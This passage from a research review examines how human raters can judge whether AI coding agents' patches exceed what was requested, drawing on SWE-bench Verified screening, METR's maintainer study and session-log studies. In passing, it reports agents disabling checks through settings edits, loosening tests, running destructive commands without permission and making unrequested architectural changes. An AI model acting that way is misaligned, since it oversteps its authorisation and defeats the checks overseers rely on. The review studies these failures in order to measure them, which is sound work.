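Many of the added tests were useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, and the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. About two-thirds of the test blocks referred to code that the fix needed. The rest include helper code and probably some tests of unrelated behaviour, which a rater would have more reason to question.

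A contribution guide or a few recent pull requests will usually show whether a fix should include a new test. The rater also needs the agent's standing instructions. *ContextWeaver* (2026) prints a checklist that its agent receives before it submits a patch, and one item is to restore any test files the agent has modified. A rater who marked that agent down for leaving out tests would be penalizing it for following the checklist.

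### Documentation, settings and leftover files

Whether a documentation or changelog edit is in scope depends most on local rules. But changing the free-delivery threshold makes a help page that says "over 50 pounds" wrong, so correcting the page is within the implied scope in any project. A generalist can spot the outdated page by reading it. If the instructions quote the project's changelog rule, a generalist can also label a changelog entry more reliably than a professional developer who has never seen the rule.

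A 2025 study offers some evidence that agents do too little of this work. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, collected 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Projects merged 475 of them, and 214 of those received further commits after the first. Two researchers classified the later commits:

| What the later commits changed | Share of the 214 revised pull requests |
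|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 47.7% |
| Documentation | 29.0% |
| Refactoring | 27.1% |
| Code style | 23.4% |
| Housekeeping, such as version numbers | 21.0% |
| Tests | 16.4% |
| Build settings | 14.0% |

The documentation figure covers 62 pull requests, or 13% of those merged, and is easy to overinterpret. Watanabe and colleagues count any commit after the first as a revision, even if the author was only continuing the work, and Claude co-wrote commits in 41.1% of the revised pull requests. The documentation category covers every kind of documentation change, so it would include a reviewer deleting text that the agent should never have written. The two raters agreed on 64.1% of labels, and one of them then proposed how to settle the rest. Watanabe and colleagues did not classify the revisions to human pull requests, which were almost as common, so the table cannot show that agents neglect documentation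 more than people do.

Some of their examples do show an agent leaving work unfinished. In one, a later commit removed a section of the installation guide that the agent's code change had made obsolete. In another, the agent had not raised the project's version number for a new release. But 29.0% isn't the rate at which agents leave work unfinished.

More recent models may do the opposite. Documentation made up 13% of the extra edits that Goel and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified. However, their method counts a changelog entry as extra even if the project requires one, because no test fails without it. They also classified every `.txt` file as documentation, which would include `requirements.txt`.

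Reviewers' comments are one place to find local rules. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Khelifi and colleagues, 2026) examines how people intervene in agent pull requests. Most interventions gave guidance, such as enforcing the project's conventions or explaining its context. But the median pull request received no comments on specific lines, and Watanabe and colleagues found no explanation for 59 of the 92 rejections in their data. Raters can learn from past reviews that a rule exists, but a lack of comments doesn't show that reviewers approved of an edit.

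Edits to settings files deserve more suspicion than edits to documentation, because an agent can use them to turn off a check that its patch fails. Such an edit can still be reasonable. Watanabe and colleagues describe a pull request in which a linter, a tool that flags doubtful code, did not work with a newer version of Go. As a stopgap, a later commit cut the number of checks and let the build continue when the linter failed. An agent that did the same unasked, to get its own patch through, would have overreached, even though the two diffs could be identical.

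Leftover scripts and debugging output are the simplest to label. If the agent wrote `reproduce_crash.py` to see the fault, and neither the user nor the project needs it, leaving it behind is overreach. A generalist can judge this from the file's name and a sentence on its purpose. Such leftovers also seem to be rare. Goel and colleagues traced only 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks of code to debugging steps, in 55 of 6,728 patches. Those figures cover successful runs of one agent product, and a model judge did most of the tracing. A script named `test_crash.py` would also have counted as a test.

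| Kind of change | What decides the label | What information settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Version raised in the manifest | Whether the fix needs a newer release, and whether a smaller step would do | Release notes, a test run on each release, and the project's rule on separate updates |
| Lock file regenerated | Whether every change follows from the manifest | The package manager's output from the same manifest |
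| New package added | Whether the project or the standard library could already do the job | A search of the repository, and the project's policy on new packages |
| Package installed only in the working environment | Whether the work needed it, and what else on the machine it affects | The command log and a description of the machine |
| New test | Whether it checks the requested behaviour, and whether the project expects tests | The test, the contribution guide and the agent's standing instructions |
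| Existing test updated | Whether the request changed the behaviour that the test checks | The request and the assertion, read together |
| Test loosened or deleted | Whether the remaining tests would still catch the fault, unless the tested code is gone | The edited test run on the old program, and a search for the tested code |
| Documentation or changelog | Whether the patch makes existing text wrong, or the project requires an entry | The existing text, the contribution guide and recent merged pull requests |
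| Settings | Whether the fix works without the edit, and whether the edit disables a check | A run with the old settings, and the maintainers' view |
| Leftover script or debugging output | Whether the user or the project has a use for it | The request, and a search for anything that uses the file |

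## Instructions and training for developer raters: the SWE-bench Verified screening

Raters need instructions as well as the release notes, the contribution guide and a working copy of the repository. The fullest public record of paid developers following written instructions dates from 2024, when OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. The developers judged the tasks rather than patches, deciding whether each issue gave enough information to act on and whether its tests demanded more than the issue did. Both questions are closely related to scope. OpenAI published the instructions and the individual labels, so other researchers could recheck the work.

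### The instructions

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* open by explaining what the labels are for. An engineer will receive only the issue text, and the tests from the original pull request will grade the solution. The rater opens that pull request, gets to know the relevant code, and then reads the issue. Links that lead out of the issue are off limits, and so is the discussion below it, because the engineer won't have them. The rater imagines being an experienced engineer who has the whole codebase but can't ask anyone for clarification, and scores the issue text from 0 to 3. The rater then studies the gold patch and the tests and scores the tests on a similar scale. In paraphrase, the scales are:

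| Score | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | The tests accept every possible solution |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but one interpretation is sensible | The tests accept most correct solutions but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | The issue is vague, and it is unclear what would count as success | The tests may reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
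| 3 | The issue is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or check something else |

OpenAI treated scores of 0 and 1 as minor and scores of 2 and 3 as reasons to discard the task. Each score level came with an example task. The rater had to explain each score in at least 100 characters, and explanations of the issue-text score had to refer to files, functions or lines where relevant. The rater also estimated how long the fix would take, reported any other major problem and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

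The written reasons make the labels much easier to check. One rater gave a 0 to an issue from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and explained that the issue included the input that caused the error, so the fault was easy to reproduce. Anyone can check that explanation against the issue, whereas a 0 without a reason could have come from a careful reading or a quick guess.

I would change the order of the steps for judging overreach, though. OpenAI's raters opened the pull request before they judged the issue, and a vague issue probably looks clearer to someone who has already seen the solution. A rater who has read the gold patch could easily treat its contents as requested and everything else in an agent's patch as extra. It would be safer for raters to write down what the request covers, using only the request and the repository, before they see any patch.

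According to a footnote, OpenAI later amended the instructions, telling raters to assume that images in an issue would be visible. Raters who had already marked an issue down because its screenshot might be missing had followed a different rule. A small trial run would catch many such gaps, and a project that changes its instructions partway should have raters redo the affected labels.

### Training

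Before the screening, OpenAI's engineers labelled 50 tasks until they were highly confident in the labels. Prospective raters had to pass onboarding tests built on these tasks and received detailed feedback along the way. OpenAI also gave raters time to get familiar with each codebase. Its announcement doesn't give the pass mark or the number of candidates who failed.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) describes a lighter procedure based on the same guidelines. Each rater had an hour of training. Two raters labelled each task separately, then reviewed each other's work until they agreed on a label. Another team prepared reference answers and checked that the outsourced labels were at least 80% accurate. This screening removed about a third of 2,456 tasks, half the share that OpenAI removed. The tasks came from different languages and had already gone through other filters, so the procedure can't explain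 the whole gap. But two raters who must agree on a label will probably drop some objections that OpenAI's rule would have kept.

### One task through the rubric: scikit-learn-14520

The instructions use scikit-learn-14520 as the example of a score of 2 for the issue text and a score of 3 for the tests. The issue concerns `TfidfVectorizer`, a class in the Python machine learning library scikit-learn that turns documents into numerical word weights. A user noticed that the class accepts a `copy` parameter but ignores it, because a later line always uses `copy=False`. The user links to both places in the code and ends by asking whether they have missed anything.

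A developer could make the parameter work by passing the user's value through, remove the parameter, or leave the code alone and document that the parameter has no effect. The project deprecated it instead. The parameter still does nothing, but anyone who uses it gets a warning that support will end in version 0.24. The hidden test checks for this warning and its wording, which the project settled on during discussion of the pull request. An agent that made the parameter work would fail the test, and so would an agent that wrote the warning in its own words.

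Labelling patches for this issue as overreach or in scope would be just as difficult. A rater who had only the issue would think the project's own patch goes too far, since the user asked about an ignored parameter and the patch deprecated part of the public interface. Passing the value through looks more modest, but it changes what the code does for everyone who already calls it. I don't think either patch deserves a confident label. A score of 2 for the issue text, given before the rater saw a patch, would explain why.

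### The most severe of three labels

Three developers labelled each task separately, and OpenAI kept the most severe label. It removed a task if any rater scored it 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. Under this rule, 38.3% of the 1,699 tasks had an underspecified issue, 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. That left about 539 tasks, from which it chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

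Raters found underspecified issues in 38.3% of the tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%, but OpenAI removed only 68.3% of the tasks, so at least 31.1% had both problems. This means at least four in five of the underspecified issues also had tests that raters considered unfair. That makes sense, because if an issue leaves out a detail, the tests may well accept only one version of it.

The 38.3% counts every task that at least one of three raters flagged as underspecified, so it is higher than the share a typical developer would flag. If raters vote independently and each flags a share *p* of the tasks, the chance that nobody flags a task is (1 − *p*)³. Setting this equal to 0.617 gives a *p* of about 15%. Under the same assumptions, if OpenAI had counted only tasks that at least two raters flagged, the same labels would have given 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 6%.

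Raters don't vote independently, since a very vague issue will look vague to most of them. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which uses OpenAI's raw labels to build a test set for model judges, reports 61 tasks that all three raters called underspecified. If they had voted independently, the expected number would be about 6. All three also objected to the tests on 321 tasks, compared with about 33 expected from independent votes.

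The number of two-to-one votes follows from these counts and from alpha, which Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, calculated from the same labels. They give 0.24 for issue clarity in their introduction, 0.21 in a later section, and 0.41 for the tests. About 590 tasks had a split vote on issue clarity, so 23% of all pairs of labels disagreed. With an alpha of 0.21 to 0.24, that much disagreement means each rater flagged 18% or 19% of the tasks on average, not 15%, and the rest is subtraction:

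| | Underspecified issue | Tests may reject valid solutions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rater objected (OpenAI's rule) | 38.3% | 61.1% |
| At least two objected, if votes were independent | 6% | 18% |
| At least two objected, estimated from the real labels | 12–14% | 38% |
| All three objected, if votes were independent | 0.3% | 2% |
| All three objected, in the real labels | 3.6% | 18.9% |

The estimated row suggests that about two-thirds of the "underspecified" verdicts each had the support of only one of the three raters. For the verdicts on tests, the share was closer to 40%.

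OpenAI wanted a set of tasks it could trust, and it had enough tasks that losing some good ones mattered little, so its rule made sense. It acknowledged that the filter was probably overzealous. A project that labels overreach usually wants an accurate rate, or labels to train an agent on, and the same rule would harm both uses. If three developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless patch, and their mistakes are independent, the rule flags 27% of harmless patches. With five developers, it flags 41%. An agent trained on such labels would learn to avoid edits that most developers accept, and a published rate would rise with the number of raters.

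The choice also affects anyone who tests a model judge against these labels. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) treats the most severe of the three scores as correct, while Oliva and colleagues use the majority. A model that agrees with two developers against a third who gave a more severe score would be wrong in the first paper and right in the second. The two rules can be compared only because OpenAI released each rater's label, which any labelling project should do.

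### How far the developers agreed

Two raters of the same task agreed on issue clarity about 77% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement, so Krippendorff's alpha is only 0.24. Krippendorff recommends a minimum of about 0.67 for labels that people intend to rely on.

Alpha is low partly because most issues were clear, and alpha, like kappa, falls when one answer is uncommon. Even allowing for this, the labels are unreliable, since no second rater shared two-thirds of the objections about clarity. All 93 developers had passed the onboarding tests, which probably showed that they understood the scale, but they still applied it with different thresholds.

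Oliva and colleagues then tried the procedure with seven raters, all software engineering researchers with at least three years of professional development experience. The raters spent a week studying OpenAI's published labels and reasons, and met daily to resolve conflicts and refine their guidelines. They also used a language model to write an introduction to each project. Over the next seven weeks they labelled 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, another collection built like SWE-bench, with two raters per task and at least one meeting a week to discuss disagreements.

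The work took about 882 hours, or a little over an hour per task. Each rater usually spent 20 to 40 minutes on a task, and switching to a new project often took up to two hours more. Alpha stayed below 0.67, ranging from 0.24 to 0.46 for issue clarity and from −0.012 (no better than chance) to 0.39 for tests. All the raters reported significant burnout.

Agreement on the tests was relatively high in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, a data-checking library that the team had already discussed in depth. It was lowest in the fourth week, with SQLGlot, which translates between SQL dialects. Oliva and colleagues blame the raters' lack of knowledge of the project, and conclude that manual labelling at scale is impractical without developers who contribute to each project. They may be right, but none of their raters was a contributor, so they could not check whether contributors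 agree more. Tiredness, or tests that were harder to judge, could also explain the weekly differences.

Labelling agent patches will probably take similar effort, though giving each rater many patches from the same repository can reduce it. A longer briefing probably won't fix the disagreement between raters, because Oliva and colleagues had a week of calibration and regular meetings and did no better overall than OpenAI's raters.

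Narrower questions may help more. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* describes how two of its authors rechecked the tasks on which OpenAI's three raters had agreed. They looked for two mistakes: calling an issue clear when key information was available only through an external link, and calling tests adequate when they required an exact error message that the issue didn't contain. The two authors reached a kappa of 0.93 on which tasks to remove. They had worked out the patterns together, which must have raised the figure, but it is also much easier to check whether an issue contains a particular message than to judge whether all reasonable solutions would pass. For overreach, a rater could answer "Does the fix still work without this edit?" or "Does the contribution guide require this file to change?" before giving an overall verdict.

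### Flaws that three developers missed

That recheck removed 148 of about 660 tasks whose tests all three developers had accepted. Most of the 148 presumably had the error-message problem, though the figure also includes tasks on which the two authors could not agree. OpenAI had warned in its instructions that the most common source of trouble was unmentioned error messages, along with new function and variable names. The raters caught some of these. On a Django task about retiring an old template filter, they marked the tests down for requiring the exact text of a warning. So the developers applied the instruction to some tasks and not to others.

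Because of the severity rule, every task that reached SWE-bench Verified had three developers who each scored both the issue and the tests 0 or 1. In an early outside check, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and judged 14 invalid. They estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark. They were deliberately strict. For example, they counted one task as invalid because its issue mentioned negative hours but its tests also covered negative minutes, though other developers could reasonably have expected a fix for both.

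OpenAI's own later check was much less favourable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, covers 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task separately, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

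| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the issue never asked for | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 had no flaws. The true share is probably higher, since the auditors did not review the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which had relied on Brand and Denain's estimate, now marks the benchmark as flawed.

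One flawed task that passed the screening comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. In pylint-4551, a user asked for diagrams of a program to show the types that developers had written next to its parameters. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer wrote as part of the solution. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails before the tests even start. Three raters approved the task, although their instructions told them to look for this problem.

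The other example, sympy-18199, is more relevant to overreach. The original pull request fixed three separate issues with one function. The agent receives the text of only one, about a missing root, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests. To pass, an agent had to fix two problems it hadn't been told about, which would normally be overreach. Around 26 of the 138 tasks have tests of this kind, and an agent trained to pass them would earn rewards for going beyond the request. In another task, django-14725, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from Django's release notes that the tests required but the issue didn't.

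A model-based check suggests that flaws are common outside the 138 tasks too. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two model judges compare each issue with its tests, and both judges flagged the tests in 117 of the 500 tasks. To check the flags, they had one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, loosen the excessive requirements in the flagged tasks. Of 2,186 agent patches that had failed those tasks, 61% then passed, compared with 29% when the model loosened the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged. This supports the flags but doesn't independently confirm them, because the same model helped choose the flagged tasks and decided what to loosen.

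One of their examples, django-13794, concerns a template filter that joins two pieces of text and returned nothing when one was "lazy", meaning that Django computes its value only when needed. A fix inside the filter would resolve the issue, but the tests also require lazy numbers to support addition, so only a change to Django's lazy objects in general will pass. A rater who sees only the issue could call the required change overreach.

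### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and those tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one review, AI agents inspected the repositories, ran tests and studied failed attempts before a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

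The engineers had trained on the benchmark's goals, the types of flaw and the edge cases. They formed a view from the task description, the tests and the gold patch before they looked at the automated analysis. They had to support each label with concrete evidence, and they escalated disagreements and low-confidence cases. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI collected confidence ratings but did not use them in the rule it described for removing tasks.

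The engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken (34.1%), and the researcher working with agents judged 200 broken (27.4%). The engineers chose the same type of flaw as the agents in 74% of cases, and they more often gave a task several labels. They judged the tests too weak in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the researcher and agents. OpenAI regards its agents as the conservative group, but it isn't clear who was right. The engineers saw only tasks that a filter had flagged, and there is no sign that OpenAI mixed in sound tasks to see how many they would reject. No human reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so some of those could be broken too. One person audited the whole set and, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

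OpenAI also renamed one flaw between its two audits. Tests that check behaviour the issue never asked for were "wide tests" in February and "underspecified prompts" in July. Either name fits sympy-18199, because its tests check more than the request specifies. Overreach labels have the same ambiguity. When an agent's patch goes further than the request, one developer may blame the agent and another may blame the request, even if they agree about what the patch does.

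### Adapting the screening to overreach

These raters did not judge whether a patch went too far, but their labels matter for overreach, mainly because an unclear request has unclear limits. If three trained developers can't agree on whether an issue makes clear what is wanted, they are unlikely to agree on which edits it authorizes.

Agents compound the problem of underspecified issues by filling in missing details themselves. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (*Interactive Agents to Overcome Underspecificity in Software Engineering*, 2025) used the definition of "underspecified" from OpenAI's rubric and had a language model remove details from the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agents, which ran on models from 2024 and 2025, almost never asked a question unless the prompt told them to. When they had to ask, they solved up to 74% more tasks than when they worked from the stripped issue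 alone. The study measured solved tasks, not unrequested edits, but an agent that guesses what the user meant will sometimes change more than the user wanted.

Brand and Denain point out that the SWE-bench Verified screening removed loosely worded issues that an engineer with more context might have solved. The remaining requests are clearer than those developers normally write, so over-editing rates measured on this benchmark, including those from Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, may not apply to everyday requests. Raters who train only on its tasks would also get little practice with the cases that are hardest to label.

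Much of the 2024 form would still work for overreach. Raters could score the clarity of the request on OpenAI's scale before they see the patch, and then score the patch on a second scale with the same structure. Nobody has tested the following wording:

| Score | Draft scale for overreach |
|---|---|
| 0 | The request states or implies every edit |
| 1 | Some edits go beyond the request, but they are small and sit in code that the fix already touches |
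| 2 | Some edits go beyond the request and need a review of their own |
| 3 | Some edits go beyond the request and change behaviour, disable a check or destroy something |

Each level needs an example patch, and raters should name the lines they object to so that someone else can undo those lines and check whether the fix still works. Scoring the request and the patch separately would also help to explain disagreements. If developers disagree about a patch whose request they all scored 0, they have different standards for patches, and more training on examples might help them agree. If they all scored the request 2, they probably need to ask whoever wrote it. The practice set should include some patches for which the correct label is that the request doesn't settle the question.

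## Project maintainers or outside developers

Oliva and colleagues attributed their raters' weak agreement partly to unfamiliar code, so it may matter which kind of expert judges a patch. The expert could be the developer who requested the change, a project maintainer, or a professional who has never seen the project, and each would know different things about what the patch should change.

Suppose the agent handles the shop's request, "Checkout rejects phone numbers with spaces", by changing the shared function, so that the account page accepts spaces too. Only the requester knows whether she cares just about checkout or mentioned it because a customer complained about it. But she may not know that the two pages share a function, in which case she never had an opinion about changing it.

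The maintainer knows the project's conventions and the reasons behind its code. For example, the account page may reject spaces because an old delivery system can't read them, with no comment in the code to explain it. The maintainer also knows whether a change to a shared function belongs in its own pull request.

An outside professional can tell whether the edit was needed by finding every page that calls the function, testing each one and working out whether a narrower fix would have been enough. But they can only guess what the requester wanted and what the project allows, unless somebody wrote that down.

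In a small company, the requester and the maintainer may be the same person. On a public project, the requester is often a user with no say in what gets merged, so the maintainers may refuse a package that the requester was happy for the agent to add.

### METR's maintainer study

The most detailed study of maintainers judging agent patches appears to be one published in March 2026 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR wanted to know how many of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests a project would merge. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the test runner pytest.

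The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For its main analysis, METR used the 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed. METR checked that assumption with the other 31 patches, which had failed the tests. Those patches covered 27 issues, and a maintainer accepted a wrongly failed patch for only one of them.

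METR uploaded each patch as a pull request to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed the pull requests on GitHub, as they would at work. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. They did not know whether a person or an agent had written a patch. Each wave of reviews contained at most one patch per issue, and METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they reviewed the same issue again.

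METR also mixed in 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 32 of them, or about 68%. METR treated this rate as the most any agent could expect and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On that scale, acceptance by maintainers averaged 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate on the automated tests. Without the scaling, the gap was 34.9 points.

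The two gaps together imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of all attempts. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly four in ten of the patches that passed, compared with nearly seven in ten of the gold patches.

The scaled figure is less precise than METR's error margins suggest, because they leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 gold patches, the true baseline could lie anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some gold patches, since their projects had merged them, and that would have inflated the baseline and made the agents look worse.

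The comparison was also uneven. Human developers usually revise a patch after review, so the gold patches were finished work, while each agent had a single attempt. METR does not claim that agents can't write mergeable patches, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also about a year old.

### What METR's categories leave out

Maintainers who rejected a patch had to give the main reason. METR offered three, and recorded rejections without a documented reason as "other".

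| Reason for rejection | What it covers | Overreach it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or the solution has bugs | Any kind, if the maintainer considered the bug more important |
| Breaks other code | The patch touches unrelated code and breaks something | Extra edits that do damage |
| Code quality | The patch is wordy or ignores the project's standards | Perhaps harmless extra edits, mixed in with complaints about style |
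| Other | No documented reason | Unknown |

"Breaks other code" is the rejection category closest to overreach, but it applies only if the extra edit did harm. If an agent fixes the crash and also rewrites `format_price` correctly, no category fits the extra edit. The maintainer could accept the patch or reject it for code quality, the same label a patch with poor variable names would get. And because METR counted each rejection under one main reason, a patch that misses the bug and damages three other files may appear only under core functionality.

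METR's preparations also removed some of the overreach that raters would otherwise have seen. It told the maintainers to ignore the project's testing requirements, because nobody had asked the agents for proper tests. It first asked maintainers to overlook leftover debugging files, then deleted the files from the patches by hand. Both choices were fair to the agents and sensible for a study of whether a fix was good enough to merge, but overreach labels have to cover leftover files and unrequested test edits. The tasks were also small. The average gold patch changed about 17 lines, and larger requests give an agent more opportunities to make changes nobody asked for.

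The 24-point gap shows that maintainers object to many patches that pass the tests, but neither the gap nor any part of it can be read as an overreach rate. The study can't show whether outside professionals would object to the same patches, because no outsider reviewed them. METR's staff reviewed agent patches for 18 tasks in an earlier project, but the human solutions there averaged more than 500 lines, and METR warns against a strict comparison.

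METR's study can't show how much maintainers agree with each other. It split the scikit-learn patches at random between the two maintainers, so they never judged the same one. The scaled gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The pytest figure could mean that pytest has stricter standards, that agents write worse patches for it, or that its one reviewer was unusually strict.

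### Core and peripheral developers

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) offers a larger but cruder comparison. The researchers collected 9,427 closed pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot or OpenAI Codex up to August 2025. For each of 1,701 developers, they calculated the share of a project's pull requests that the person had written or reviewed. They called roughly the top fifth "core" developers and the rest "peripheral". Core developers are probably similar to maintainers, but the cut-off depends on activity, not on who decides what to merge.

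Among the 6,819 accepted pull requests, core developers added their own commits to 28.3% of theirs (300 of 1,060) after the agent's first submission, and peripheral developers to 23.5% of theirs (1,353 of 5,759). Core developers may have stricter standards or wider authority, or the two groups may have worked on different tasks.

Authority to merge explains little of the difference between core and peripheral developers. Calculated from numbers that Cynthia and colleagues give for a later analysis, the developer who assigned the task to the agent also merged the result in 92% of the peripheral developers' accepted pull requests and 96% of the core developers'. Nearly everyone in the data could merge their own work, so the peripheral developers were hardly outsiders. Core developers merged into the project's main branch more often (85.8% against 77.8%), and may have felt that code there had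 to be tidier.

The two groups' tasks differed slightly. Documentation and testing made up 42.7% of the core developers' accepted pull requests and about 38% of the peripheral developers'. That difference could account for most of the gap only if developers revised nearly all documentation and testing work and hardly anything else. Tasks of the same type could still differ in difficulty, and Cynthia and colleagues did not compare the two groups within a type.

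Stricter standards among core developers best fit the rest of the evidence. Core developers were less likely to merge without running any automated checks (11.2% against 19.1%) and more likely to merge after every check had succeeded (51.2% against 43.1%). They also wrote more review comments per pull request (3.6 against 2.0). Cynthia and colleagues call the comment figures medians, but a median of whole numbers can't be 3.6, so they are probably averages.

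Even so, this is weak evidence about scope. Core developers mostly refactored the agent's code or improved its documentation, and a refactoring can remove needless edits or add ones the agent missed. Cynthia and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the size of the revisions or the reasons for them. They also report 4,339 modified pull requests in describing their method but 1,653 in their results, without explaining the discrepancy, so the percentages call for some caution.

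One of their examples comes closer to overreach. Copilot had made eight commits that moved files and reorganized components in a web dashboard. A core developer then made 19 commits of his own, adding 1,154 lines and deleting 1,126, and reverted one of the agent's commits because it "caused issues or was not needed". Whether to label that commit as overreach depends on which of the two reasons applied, and the commit history did not make that clear.

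### Does knowing the code change the comments?

Familiarity with a project could help a reviewer see that an edit is unnecessary, or it could make the reviewer more attached to the existing code. Cynthia and colleagues offer a little evidence that it helps. In a sample of 340 review comments, core developers more often proposed a different way to solve the problem (18.2% of their comments), while peripheral developers more often asked for the code to be reorganized (17.6%). A reviewer has to know that a more suitable function exists to tell an agent to use it throughout a file, whereas a reviewer can object to the order of sections after reading only the patch. But across all the categories, the two groups' comments did not differ significantly.

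Reviewers who don't know a project may struggle to understand a patch before they can judge its scope. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Bacchelli and Bird in which code reviewers had the most trouble understanding the changes. In the paper's own survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 55% had difficulty with large changes or changes across several files. An agent that does too much produces such patches, so an outside rater may overlook the unnecessary part, or flag the patch for its size without having found one.

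None of these studies gave the same patches to reviewers who knew the code and reviewers who didn't and compared their objections to scope.

### What requesters object to

Requesters judge scope while the agent is working. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested. Misunderstanding the task (65%) and choosing a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) were more common reasons. The figures count developers rather than incidents, and the respondents volunteered through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so they aren't a representative sample.

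Logs of real sessions give a closer view. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, gathered almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had chosen to record their work with coding agents. A model labelled each message that followed an agent's turn as one of four things:

- a correction, which gives the agent missing information or a new direction
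- a rejection, which refuses or undoes the work without explaining what to do instead
- a failure report, which tells the agent that its code doesn't work
- no objection

In sessions with Claude Code, users objected after about 46% of their prompts and interrupted the agent after about another 4.5%. These figures don't measure overreach, because the labeling scheme has no category for it. "You changed the wrong file" and "actually, let's do X instead" both count as corrections, although the agent is at fault in the first and the user may simply have had a better idea in the second. The model that applied the labels also correctly identified whether the user had objected at all in only 79 of 100 test messages.

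Two annotators who separately sorted 90 messages into the four categories reached a kappa of 0.83. Trained developers agreed far less on whether a SWE-bench issue was clear. The tasks are different, but it makes sense that raters find it easier to recognize a requester's objection than to work out whether a stranger would have objected.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated overreach from other complaints. They combined an earlier release of SWE-chat with a larger collection, for a total of 20,574 sessions, and used a model to identify where developers objected and what had gone wrong. Of 16,118 such episodes, 10.2% involved "self-initiated overreach", in which the agent went beyond the stated scope, or about 8 overreach episodes per 100 sessions.

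This figure is probably too low for overreach as defined here. Tang and colleagues put agents that broke an explicit instruction in a separate, much larger category (38.3%). One agent in that category turned a minimal database change into a full migration procedure, and others ran destructive commands without permission. Both are overreach, but the category also includes agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, so it isn't clear how much of it is overreach.

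Two patterns recurred in the 10.2%. Some agents treated a narrow task as permission to add infrastructure or change the architecture, which an outside developer could usually see from the request and the patch. Others edited the code when the user had only asked a question or requested an explanation. A rater can catch that only by reading the conversation, because a sensible edit will look acceptable on a labelling form that shows just a one-line task summary and a diff.

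Requesters also accepted things that another judge would have flagged. When Tang and colleagues checked 100 episodes that the model had extracted, they found that it had repeatedly flagged behaviour that violated its own expectations, although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. A second pass by the model then discarded 46% of all extracted episodes as unsupported. An outside professional could easily make the same mistake of objecting on the developer's behalf, particularly if the instructions have primed them to look for overreach.

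But requesters also have weaknesses as raters. They object only to what they notice. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% where they shared the writing. That could mean that the agent's code suited them better, or that they had stopped checking it. Some requesters also change their minds partway through, then fault the agent for not meeting a request they hadn't yet made when it acted.

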